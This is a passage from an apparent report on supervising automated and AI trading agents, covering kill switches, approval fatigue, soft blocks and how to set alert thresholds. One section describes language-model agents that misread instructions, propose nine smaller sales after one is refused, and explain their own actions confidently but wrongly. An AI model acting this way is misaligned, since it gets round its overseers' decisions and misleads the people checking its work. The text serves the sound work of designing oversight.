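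Profit and loss is harder still to read, because it moves all day for reasons that have nothing to do with faults. Suppose a fault costs an agent *d* euros a minute, and its profit also fluctuates at random with a standard deviation of *σ* euros a minute. After *n* minutes, the fault has cost *nd*, while the random fluctuations have a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. If the supervisor treats a loss as suspicious once it exceeds two standard deviations, the cost of the fault reaches that level when

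*n* = (2*σ*/*d*)².

If a fault loses €200 a minute and profits normally fluctuate by €1,000 a minute, the fault takes 100 minutes to detect, by which time the firm has lost €20,000. If the market becomes five times as volatile, the same fault takes 2,500 minutes to detect, about five trading days in London, and the firm loses €500,000. Detection time grows with the square of volatility. Real profits fluctuate less regularly than this, but the relationship explains why a steady loss can go unnoticed for so long in a volatile market.

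One incident in Leaver's thesis followed a similar course. A trader changed a shared file of freight prices without telling the middle office, which calculates the desk's profits, so its estimates were wrong for several days. The error was hard to see because the position was small and produced little profit or loss. The middle office found it once its estimate had drifted far enough from the freight desk's.

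Comparing two estimates of the same quantity makes errors easier to see than watching either one alone, because both estimates move with freight prices and most of the market's noise cancels out. A supervisor can check a trading agent the same way, by comparing its actual position with an independent calculation of what the position should be.

### Displays for monitoring an algorithm

Good displays might offset some of these disadvantages. Li, who asked some participants in a Waterloo simulation to find faults in a trading algorithm, compared conventional trading screens with "ecological" displays. Ecological displays are based on an analysis of how the whole system works and are meant to help people with problems that nobody anticipated.

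In Li's first experiment, with 24 participants, the ecological display did not improve fault detection. Li then corrected flaws in the automation's design, left the displays unchanged and recruited another 24 people. This time the ecological display significantly improved detection. A better monitoring screen may therefore help a firm little if the trading agent it monitors is badly designed.

After a pilot study, Li, Wang and Burns (2018), in *Improved Monitoring Performance of Financial Trading Algorithms Using a Graphical Display*, also tested a graphical display for monitoring algorithm failures, with a modified algorithm. The new display again supported participants better. The participants had a basic understanding of computer algorithms, less than a firm would expect of a supervisor, so the benefit to an experienced professional may be larger or smaller.

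In *Ecological interface design for financial trading*, however, the same kind of display made no difference to trading performance, but participants held significantly larger positions when they used it. In both of Li's experiments, participants also made riskier trading decisions with ecological displays. A display that helps risk officers find faults might therefore encourage traders to take more risk, so a firm should test it separately with each group.

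### People in charge of trading robots

People who monitor automation in laboratory studies usually oversee something that somebody else designed and started, but many traders choose their own agents, set them up and decide when to stop them. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) gave participants this kind of control in *Humans in charge of trading robots*. The 137 participants, from the University of Melbourne and Monash University, traded in 17 sessions, nearly all with eight people.

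Each session had one share, which paid a random dividend after each of 15 periods. The dividend averaged 50 cents, so the share was worth $7.50 in experimental money at the start, lost 50 cents every period and ended worthless. Participants knew this. The researchers could therefore measure exactly how far each price was from the share's true value, which nobody can do in a live market. Earlier experiments with such shares had often produced bubbles, in which people pay far more than the remaining dividends are worth.

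Participants in 13 of the sessions could start a robot and keep trading by hand. A "maker" robot kept an order waiting in the market at a chosen price. A "taker" robot waited until someone else offered a good enough price and then traded. The sessions differed in how much control participants had once a robot was running.

| Treatment | Sessions | Rule | Average distance of prices from true value |
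|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4 | No robots | $1.79 |
| No Commitment | 7 | Participants could halt and replace a robot at any time | $1.72 |
| Commitment | 3 | A robot could not be halted during the period | $2.09 |
| Penalty | 3 | As under Commitment, with a penalty for not starting a robot in time | $1.61 |

Robots did not improve prices. Bubbles appeared with and without them, and the differences in the last column are not statistically significant. The researchers had expected an improvement, because choosing a robot forces people to think ahead, and they had expected it to be greatest under Commitment.

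Robots also made trading more expensive at first. In the first ten periods, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was significantly wider in the robot sessions than in the manual ones. The researchers suggest that participants chose cautious robots because they did not yet know how others would trade.

Sudden crashes and surges were several times as frequent in the robot sessions as in the manual ones, especially in the first period. But when Asparouhova and colleagues controlled for period and treatment, only the Penalty sessions had significantly more than the manual sessions. They conclude that forcing people to use robots caused the increase, and that having robots available did not. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only three Penalty sessions, all in 2023, and the four manual sessions took place in 2017 with different instructions.

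Trades that involved a manual order had estimated odds of being part of a crash about 65% lower than trades between two robots. People may have steadied the market, or they may have traded by hand at calmer moments. However, small manual orders that triggered a trade immediately were associated with more price surges.

The experiment shows that people will use a stop button. Under No Commitment, each group started an average of 11.2 robots per period and halted 9.4. The experiment did not measure missed faults, because the researchers planted none and the robots worked as programmed. The participants also had advantages over a risk officer in the seventh hour of watching other people's agents, since they had chosen the robots themselves, were earning money from the result and only had to watch for a few minutes.

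Stopping a robot did not always settle the market. In the first period of the first No Commitment session, participants started 35 robots, although no more than five were running at any moment. The researchers attribute the large price swings in that period to participants repeatedly halting one robot and starting another. Each participant may have had a good reason for every change, but the changes made the market more volatile for the others.

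## Choosing what stops automatically and what a person decides

The trader at Citigroup took about ten minutes to notice the mistaken order, and Knight Capital's staff watched the wrong positions grow for 45 minutes, unable to stop them. A firm that relies on people to stop every fault must be able to withstand delays like these. If it cannot, software has to stop the fault, and a person can then decide what happens next.

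### A time budget for each fault

For each fault it can foresee, a firm can work out who should stop it in five steps:

1. Estimate the agent's trading rate during the fault, using the fastest rate it could plausibly reach.
2. Set the largest unintended exposure the firm is willing to accept.
3. Divide that exposure by the trading rate to find how much time there is.
4. Add up the time a person would need to stop the agent.
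5. Automate the stop if the person would be too late.

The exposure that builds up while a person responds is

exposure = trading rate × (alert delay + noticing + diagnosis + decision + action).

The alert delay runs from the start of the fault until the alert appears on the screen. The supervisor then has to notice the alert, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it.

Citigroup's agent sold an average of about US$100 million of shares a minute. At that pace, it would sell about US$8 million during a five-second alert delay, and about US$100 million more for each minute a person took to respond. The trader had meant to sell US$58 million in total, an amount the agent would have passed after about 35 seconds.

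According to the FCA's account, about ten minutes passed before the trader saw the unexpected position. At the average pace of selling, roughly US$1.05 billion would have been sold in that time. Finding the error and cancelling the basket took another three and a half minutes, enough to sell about US$350 million more. Even a trader who noticed the first sale immediately, but took as long to find the error and cancel, would therefore have sold about six times the intended amount.

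Citigroup lost US$48 million, about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold, or roughly US$3.5 million a minute. A firm can measure either exposure or loss, but exposure is easier to estimate in advance because loss also depends on how the market reacts.

Suppose a desk will accept up to €2 million of unintended exposure from any one fault, and its supervisor needs four minutes to stop an agent. The faults below are invented, and the figures assume that every order is filled.

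| Fault | Unintended trading per minute | Time until €2 million | Who should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sends 600 duplicate orders a second, each for €10,000 | €360 million | A third of a second | Software |
| An agent loses count of its purchases and keeps buying | €3 million | 40 seconds | Software |
| An agent buys twice its intended share of the market's volume | €100,000 | 20 minutes | The supervisor, with an automatic stop after 15 minutes |
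| An agent hedges slightly too little | €5,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes | The supervisor |

The four minutes are the least certain figure in this calculation. A supervisor who is on the telephone may take ten minutes to notice an alert, or may miss it, so the desk should plan for slow or missed responses rather than average ones. The agent that buys too much of the market's volume therefore also needs an automatic stop. The supervisor has plenty of time to deal with it, but software should suspend it if nobody has responded after 15 minutes.

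Software can stop only the faults it can detect. For other faults, such as small purchases of the wrong share, the firm can give the supervisor more time by lowering the agent's maximum trading rate. Halving that rate doubles the time before the exposure becomes unacceptable.

UK regulators have shown fairly clearly how they want software to stop oversized orders. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, concludes that they expect four hard blocks, which limit the value of a basket, the value of an order in a single stock, an order's price, and its size relative to the stock's average daily volume.

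A hard block takes the decision away from traders only if they cannot change the limit themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in an automated quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the firm's policy required. They raised it 31 times. The traders did not know they needed approval, which suggests the system should have enforced the rule.

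### Decisions that suit a person

Some decisions depend on information that the software doesn't have. When an agent suddenly trades faster, the cause may be takeover news or a faulty count, and a supervisor can read the news or call the client to find out. If the agent has all day to complete an order, a short pause does little harm, so software can suspend it while the supervisor decides whether the change was legitimate.

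A person should decide whether to resume an agent, because the software that suspended it usually detects only that the agent crossed a limit. At Citigroup, the desk that monitored internal orders could release suspended orders back to the market. If someone had dismissed the 242 suspensions on the morning of the mistaken basket as a nuisance and released the orders, the incident would have been much worse. A sensible rule is that nobody resumes an agent until they can say what caused the suspension.

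The supervisor also has to consider orders that depend on one another. Citigroup lost US$2.7 million in 2018 after staff resubmitted a purchase but not the matching sale. Linklaters concludes that monitoring systems should link related orders, so that nobody releases one without seeing the other.

Withdrawing from the market can also need judgement, because an abrupt stop may leave the firm with an open position. Suppose an agent has bought €10 million of shares but has sold only €7 million of the futures that should offset them. If software halts both sides, a 2% fall in the market costs the firm €60,000 on the unhedged €3 million. If the agent can still trade futures correctly, the supervisor could let it finish selling them. Otherwise, the supervisor could sell the futures by hand or sell some of the shares.

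None of these choices has to delay the automatic stop. Once the agent has stopped trading, the open position gains or loses value with the market but stays the same size. A person can usually take a few minutes to deal with €3 million of unhedged shares, but not while the agent is adding another €3 million every minute.

### What a wrongful stop costs

An automatic stop will sometimes halt an agent that is working properly. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful stop, *S* the amount that a rightful stop saves compared with waiting for a person, and *p* the probability that a stop is rightful. Automation pays if *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means that

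*p* > *W*/(*W* + *S*).

If a wrongful stop costs a firm €10,000 and a rightful one saves it €490,000, the firm breaks even when one stop in 50 is rightful. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, may lose much more when its agent stops. If each wrongful stop costs it €200,000 and a rightful one still saves €490,000, nearly three stops in ten must be rightful for it to break even.

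These costs vary. A volatile market may trigger automatic stops on several properly working agents at once, just when the firm most needs them to hedge its positions. A wrongful stop also costs less if a supervisor can check the agent and restart it within a minute, so the firm still needs a supervisor even when stops are automatic.

The formula also leaves out how people react. After 49 pointless stops, staff may well ask for a looser limit and get it before the fiftieth. A looser limit can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone, as Citigroup's price-move limit did.

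### Letting one person use the kill function

The main argument for letting one person use the kill function alone is that every extra approval takes time. In May 2021, Citigroup flooded an exchange with orders, and the exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, an IT support team asked the Electronic Execution desk for approval and then cancelled the parent order by hand, finishing by 14:45. At 600 orders a second, Citigroup would have sent roughly 650,000 more orders in those 18 minutes. The regulator does not say how long the approval took, and the IT team may have spent most of the time finding the right order.

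The case against letting one person cancel every order in the firm is that they can misread a screen. A second person might have known that the alarming position was intended. Cancelling everything would also cancel the hedging orders of agents that were working properly. A person with sole authority could also misuse it, though a firm can deter this by recording who used the function and why.

The argument for speed is usually stronger. A firm can usually resubmit an order that it cancelled by mistake, perhaps at a worse price, but it can rarely undo a trade. One person should therefore be able to stop an agent or a desk, but restarting it should require two people. The supervisor should stop only what is necessary to contain the fault.

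Deciding whether to stop all of the firm's trading is harder because a mistake would cost far more. If a second person can always answer within the time budget, the firm can reasonably require their agreement. If not, one person must be able to act alone and know that the firm will not punish a reasonable mistake. Without that assurance, a junior supervisor who has the authority to stop trading may still telephone a manager first.

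The firm also has to keep track of what happens after trading stops. In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading business could leave it unable to effectively monitor when staff used a kill switch and when trading resumed.

### Approving every order, approving exceptions or watching

Besides approving every order or only watching, a supervisor can approve just the unusual ones.

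| Arrangement | What happens if the supervisor is busy | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every order | Trading waits | A few large orders with no urgent deadline | People start to approve without reading |
| Approve exceptions | Ordinary orders continue and unusual ones wait | Orders that are large, rare or hard to reverse | A fault made up of ordinary orders gets through |
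| Watch and intervene | Trading continues | Many small orders whose faults build up slowly | Nobody may notice the fault |

Having a trader approve every order soon becomes impractical. If a trader spent ten seconds on each of the pension fund's 1,000 child orders, approving a single instruction would take 2 hours and 47 minutes. Three instructions of that size would fill almost the whole trading day in London.

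People who have to check everything may also dislike the work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The workshops collected people's experiences, so they do not show which approach finds more errors.

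Technology companies increasingly favour requiring human approval only for exceptional actions. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise recommends logging low-risk steps for later review and reserving previews and approvals for high-impact ones. Both recommendations rest on arguments about design rather than tests.

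Citigroup introduced an exception of this kind after its 2018 loss. It told the Prudential Regulation Authority that traders would need a senior desk head's approval before sending an order with no price limit. This rule is easy to apply because software can check whether an order has a price limit. An agent that miscounts its child orders is harder to catch because each one looks ordinary, so the exception has to depend on the running total.

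Two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability, probably because the second system was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. A firm choosing between trading agents should therefore compare how many orders each would refer to a person, as well as how often each is right.

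The person reviewing an exception should also be able to correct it. Amazon's service for building AI agents lets developers either ask a person for a simple confirmation or hand control to a person who can change the details. With the second option, a supervisor who sees an order for 5 million shares could change it to 500,000 instead of rejecting it and starting again.

### Why approvals become routine

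If 199 of every 200 approval requests are harmless, a careful reviewer delays the work 199 times to catch one problem. Most people will eventually start to skim. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can therefore make a system less safe, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones.

According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity report the same problem with their own products. Both describe approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation requests and stop examining them, as a core weakness of this form of control. The companies have an interest in selling agents that ask less often, but the weakness is unflattering to them.

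*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents that handled users' files. Gaps in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request might name a routine-looking program without showing the code hidden inside it. The analysis covers only problems, so it cannot show how often human approval works.

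*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners' decisions about what agents may do, warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of what people want, since they may approve requests because they are tired. If a trader has approved 300 similar orders, the desk should find out whether the trader was reading the requests before it concludes that the limit is too strict. The paper also recommends that requests make clear what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it.

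### Designing a soft block

Linklaters suggests that the design of Citigroup's pop-up may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, and compares it to the terms and conditions on a website. A better soft block would have shown a single figure for the whole basket, US$444 billion, beside the warning limit of US$100 million.

Showing the correct total may still not be enough, since the Citigroup trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that displayed it. The word "Verify" did not help Skitka's participants either. A soft block should therefore require something the trader cannot supply by clicking.

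The software could ask the trader to type the intended value of the basket before it displays the calculated one. The Citigroup trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have compared this with US$444 billion and held the order. If the calculated value appeared first, the trader could copy it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend that people who oversee AI agents record their own view before seeing the system's recommendation. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test the idea on traders. Mitchell et al. also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, so a firm should expect complaints.

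The trader should also have to type the reason for an override, and a colleague should be able to check it, for example by looking up the reference number of the client's instruction.

To prevent a bulk override, the software should group warnings that have the same cause and ask for one decision about each group. The trader would then decide separately about the basket's total value and about orders that were too large for their markets. If the trader had to dismiss all 711 warnings one by one, they would probably click through them quickly.

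An order should stay on hold while data is missing, because a desk that cannot calculate the order's value has a good reason not to send it. Citigroup's trader could override the warning about the basket's value even though the warning showed no total.

A soft block like this might take half a minute to complete. That delay is acceptable for an unusual basket, but traders would soon look for a way round the block if it appeared forty times a day.

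### Agents that learn or use a language model

An agent with fixed rules can have bugs, but its developers can list what it should do. A learning agent may respond to an unfamiliar market in a way nobody saw in testing. A language-model agent can also misunderstand its instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with the available software tools and observes the result. The software around the model can make the agent wait for approval at chosen points.

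Suppose a trader holds €20 million of bank shares and tells the agent to cut the holding by 10%. The agent reads this as cutting it *to* 10%, and sells €18 million instead of €2 million. Every order may have a sensible size and price. A firm cannot list every possible misunderstanding, so the automatic limits have to apply whatever the cause. They might restrict which shares the agent can trade and how far it can change a position in an hour without approval. These limits should be in software that the model cannot change.

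Supervisors will also find this work harder to judge than a computer program. Reid and colleagues say that language-model agents do best in software engineering, partly because errors there show up quickly, and struggle most where nobody can check the result right away. In trading, the mistaken sale of bank shares could still make money if their price then fell, so the error might go unnoticed.

Recent studies of people overseeing language-model agents mostly concern programming, and none of those discussed here observed live trading. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. They set limits beforehand, agreed a plan with the agent, gave it small tasks and reviewed the results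 afterwards. A trading desk can copy the preparation, but it can't rely as much on later review, because a trade is usually final, while a developer can often discard bad code before anyone uses it.

A supervisor can appear careful and still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 users, participants ran tests and inspected an agent's code but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably. A supervisor of a trading agent could check profits and message rates without comparing the agent's position with the client's instruction. The approval screen should show the position and the instruction side by side, so that the supervisor does not have to think to compare them.

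When something goes wrong, the supervisor should suspend the agent's access to the market rather than try to correct the agent with new instructions, because suspension works even if the model misinterprets a message. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found correcting an agent mid-task inefficient and unreliable. One had to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

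Rejecting a single order may not be enough either. If the supervisor refuses the sale of €18 million of bank shares, the agent may propose nine sales of €2 million. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends giving users separate ways to deny one action and to rule out a whole approach. Here, the supervisor needs to be able to forbid any further sale of bank shares until someone corrects the instruction.

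### Whether the agent's explanation helps

A language-model agent can explain its actions in writing, which might save the supervisor time. If it writes that it is "selling 90% of the bank shares, as instructed", a trader who gave a different instruction can see the misunderstanding at once. But a fluent explanation can make a bad order sound reasonable.

So far, there is better experimental evidence for making human oversight faster than for making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long record of the agent's steps interspersed with summaries. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.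 A trading desk would be worse off if its staff became more confident without becoming more accurate, unless the time saved outweighed the loss of extra checks they might otherwise have made.

The interviews suggest how an agent's explanations can mislead people. Several developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. Another developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded so confident that they could not tell when. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that people rarely examine explanations closely and can become attached to the first answer they see.

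Explanations also take time to read. At an ordinary reading speed, a 300-word explanation takes about a minute and a quarter. In that time, an agent trading at Citigroup's pace would sell another US$125 million of shares. Software should therefore suspend a fast agent before the supervisor starts to read.

The supervisor should first compare the client's instruction with the firm's own position records, then use the agent's explanation to find out why they differ. If the agent reports that it has sold €2 million of bank shares and the records show €18 million, the agent should stay suspended even if its explanation sounds convincing.

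## Setting alert thresholds and acceptable error rates

Automatic stops and alerts both need a threshold at which they trigger. "Error-rate threshold" can mean three different numbers: the agent's error rate at which the firm stops it, the rate of misses and false alarms the firm accepts from its alerting system, or the reliability below which an alerting system does its users more harm than good. Confusing them can be expensive. For example, a desk head who has read that automated aids help once they are more than 70% reliable might buy an alerting system that is right in 99.9% of its checks, then find that more than 99% of its alerts are false.

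### How many rejected orders should stop an agent

Suppose an exchange normally rejects 0.5% of an agent's orders for harmless reasons, such as a price that has just moved. The agent sends 100,000 orders a day, and the desk counts rejections in windows of 1,000 orders, or about five minutes. A normal window contains five rejections on average, and a fault that triples the rejection rate raises that to 15.

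Normal windows vary by chance, so the desk cannot simply stop the agent at the sixth rejection. If the rejections are independent of one another and their rate is constant, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. When the average is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* rejections is

*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

Adding up these probabilities shows how each threshold would perform.

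| Rejections that trigger | Normal windows that trigger by chance | How often that happens | Windows with a tripled rate that trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 3.2% | About three times a day | 93% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | About once every two days | 82% |
| 15 or more | 0.02% | About once in 44 days | 53% |
| 20 or more | 0.00003% | Less than once a century | 12% |

A threshold of 15 catches only about half of the faulty windows, but if the fault continues, the probability of catching it rises to 78% within two windows and 90% within three, or about 15 minutes. A worse fault can trigger the alert much sooner. If the exchange starts to reject everything, the agent reaches 15 rejections in under five seconds, and the alert fires then if the software triggers on the fifteenth rejection rather than at the end of the window.

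The 44 days apply to one agent and one measure. A desk with 50 such agents would have about one false alert a day, and more if it also watched message rates and positions.

### How markets break the assumptions

Rejections often come in bursts. When an exchange halts a share, it may reject every order the agent sends in that share until the agent stops sending them. Suppose a normal window still has five rejections on average, but they arrive in groups of five, each with a single cause. Three groups then reach the threshold of 15, which happens by chance in 8% of windows. The desk gets eight false alerts a day instead of one every 44 days. Even the threshold of 20, which looked far too cautious in the table, would produce about two false alerts a day.

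The normal rejection rate also changes during the day. If it is 1% in the first hour of trading, about 8% of the windows in that hour will reach 15 rejections, causing roughly one false alert every morning.

A desk can set a separate threshold for the market opening and exclude rejections explained by a trading halt. It should be careful about counting repeated rejections as one, because the supervisor needs to know when an agent makes the same mistake forty times. Comparing the agent with others that trade the same shares is safer. If they all have more rejections than usual, the market is the more likely cause.

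The best way to check the arithmetic is to run a proposed threshold on several months of the agent's past orders and count how often it would have triggered. This method doesn't assume independence, but it requires a lot of data. For example, if the threshold never triggers in 60 normal days, the desk can be 95% confident only that false alerts will average no more than one every 20 days.

### Using costs to choose the threshold

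The table shows the trade-off at each threshold, but a firm's choice should also depend on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let *p* be the base rate, here the share of windows in which the agent has the fault. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. When the desk sees a particular number of rejections, *x*, the expected cost of alerting is proportional to (1 − *p*) × P(*x* if normal) × *F*. The expected cost of staying silent is proportional to *p* × P(*x* if faulty) × *M*. Alerting is cheaper when

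P(*x* if faulty) / P(*x* if normal) > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*F*/*M*].

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation with a fault divided by its probability without one. In the example, 12 rejections are about 24 times as probable at the tripled rate as at the normal rate, and 15 rejections are about 650 times as probable.

The same rule works for automatic stops if *F* is the cost of a wrongful stop and *M* is the amount that a rightful stop saves. Suppose the fault affects one window in 1,000, or one every ten days. If a firm loses €10,000 from a wrongful stop and saves €490,000 from a rightful one, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 999 × 10,000/490,000, or about 20, so the firm should stop the agent at 12 rejections. For the market maker that loses €200,000 from each wrongful stop and saves the same €490,000 from a rightful one, the ratio has to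 exceed about 408, so it should stop the agent at 15.

The threshold should be higher for rarer faults. If the fault affected one window in 10,000, the first firm would need a likelihood ratio above about 204 and should stop the agent at 14 rejections instead of 12.

Few firms know precisely what a miss or a false alarm costs, but they can work out the cost ratio their alert threshold implies. If one window in 1,000 is faulty, a threshold of 15 makes sense only if a miss costs less than five times as much as a false alarm. A desk head who thinks a miss costs fifty times as much should lower the threshold to 12.

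### When nearly every alert is false

The rule assumes that the supervisor handles every alert properly. This is doubtful when faults are very rare, because most alerts are then false alarms, even if the system is accurate.

Suppose a desk's software makes 20,000 checks a day and one fault occurs in ten days, a base rate of one in 200,000 checks. The desk can choose between a sensitive system and a stricter one. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real fault.

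| | Sensitive system | Stricter system |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Alerts a day | About 20 | About 2 |
| False alerts in ten days | 200 | 20 |
| Expected real alerts in ten days | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Positive predictive value | Under 0.5% | About 4% |
| Real alerts that people act on properly (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Faults caught in the end | 47.5% | 72% |

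With these figures, the stricter system catches more faults although its software misses more. This result depends on the two human percentages, which are assumptions. The sensitive system would do as well if the supervisor acted properly on 76% of its real alerts. A firm might achieve that with a short, well-designed check, and the sensitive system would then be the better choice if the firm had time to handle ten times as many alerts.

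The base rate, or how often real problems occur, can change the share of alerts that are real even if the detector stays the same. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler (2024) gave 125 students a tracking task and an aid that looked for threats in images. The aid always flagged 80% of the threats and 40% of the harmless trials. Only 18% of the alarms were real in the group where 10% of trials contained a threat, compared with 67% in the group where half did. Likewise, if a trading firm makes its agents more reliable but leaves its alerts unchanged, a smaller share of those alerts will be real.

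An alert that is 99.5% likely to be false can still be worth checking. Schuler sets out a rule, proposed by Yang, for when a person should check an alarm, obey it without checking or disregard it. Checking is better than disregarding when the positive predictive value is greater than the cost of a check divided by the benefit of catching a fault, including the loss avoided. If a check costs €10 and catching a fault is worth €100,000, an alert deserves a check as long as it has more than one chance in 10,000 of being real. The sensitive system's alerts are almost fifty times as likely as that to be real. Schuler says the strategy still needs empirical validation. It also describes what people should do, which may differ from what a tired supervisor does after 150 false alerts.

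A firm can sometimes improve its alerts by requiring two signs of a fault. For example, the software might raise an alert only when an agent has bought more than its instruction allows and its position also differs from the exchange's records. If each sign has a 95% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, the combined alert catches 90% of faults and produces one false alert in 50 days. About four alerts in five would be real. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a single delayed data feed could produce both signs, so the firm should test the combined alert on past data before relying on it.

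### Where the 70% figure comes from

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon published the best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method and then repeats the analysis differently.

Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies that compared people working with and without an imperfect aid, and found that an aid less than 70% reliable was more likely to harm performance than to improve it. In every study, the participants could see the raw data and knew that the aid could be wrong. Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons plus one if the aid significantly improved performance, minus one if it significantly worsened it and zero otherwise, with a few scores of plus or minus two. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence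 interval from 63% to 77%.

Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of participants, so Rein and colleagues measured the size of each effect instead. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of them from the earlier set. Their fitted line of effect size against reliability crossed zero at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. One aid that was right 67% of the time greatly helped people with a visual search, while another that was right 80% of the time gave no measurable benefit to people operating simulated drones.

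All the harmful effects in the newer analysis came from two studies by the same research group, which used very similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossover to estimate. The broad finding that better aids help more therefore has much stronger support than the 70% crossover estimate.

A more basic problem for trading alerts is that these analyses define reliability as the share of all decisions the aid gets right, including correct decisions not to raise an alert. Software that never raises an alert is useless, but with one fault in 200,000 checks it would be 99.9995% reliable, which is higher than both systems in the table.

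Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed their test when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and failed when they counted none. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs belonged in the test. A trading firm also has to decide which of its checks to count. It could count only those made when a competent supervisor might have wondered whether something was wrong, such as during a sudden rise in an agent's buying, and leave out the thousands that found nothing unusual.

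Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies also produced a figure near 70%. As alarms' positive predictive value rose, people more often obeyed them without checking and less often checked them, and the two rates crossed at a value near 70%. This crossover describes how people respond to alarms, whereas Wickens and Dixon's describes whether an aid improves performance. The evidence for Schuler's crossover is thin, because only three of the studies reported how often people checked alarms. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between positive predictive value and the benefit of an aid, so people may be more willing to believe an alert without performing better.

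### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alerting system. In Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, compliance is the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting when there is none. For example, a supervisor who suspends an agent as soon as an alert appears is complying, while one who spends the afternoon on the phone because no alert has appeared is relying.

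In principle, each type of error should affect only one of these tendencies, because false alarms give people a reason to doubt alerts, while misses give them a reason to doubt that all is well when there is no alert. Meyer suggested in 2001 that the two errors have different effects, and *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how separate those effects are.

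In one experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had aids that made 32 errors in 80 trials, all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other. Participants were told which type of error to expect.

The effects of misses matched the theory's predictions. People whose aid missed failures tracked the target less well than people with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They still trusted the alerts they got and responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect aid.

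False alarms harmed performance more. People using the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alert, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with no aid. They also tracked the target less well while the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure, so they could have trusted its silence completely. An earlier eye-tracking experiment had suggested the same problem, but it was too small to be conclusive. In Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, people using an aid with many false alarms looked more at the raw data and less at their other work.

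Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to regard the whole system as unreliable. False alarms also interrupt people, who may start checking the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alert quickly. The experiment could not separate these two explanations.

Firms should not always prefer misses to false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a tracking task while an aid that was right about 75% of the time warned them of nearby aircraft. The aid made ten false alarms and ten misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and four misses in the other. Pilots in the second experiment complied with the alerts less, but they were more accurate and did better at the tracking task.

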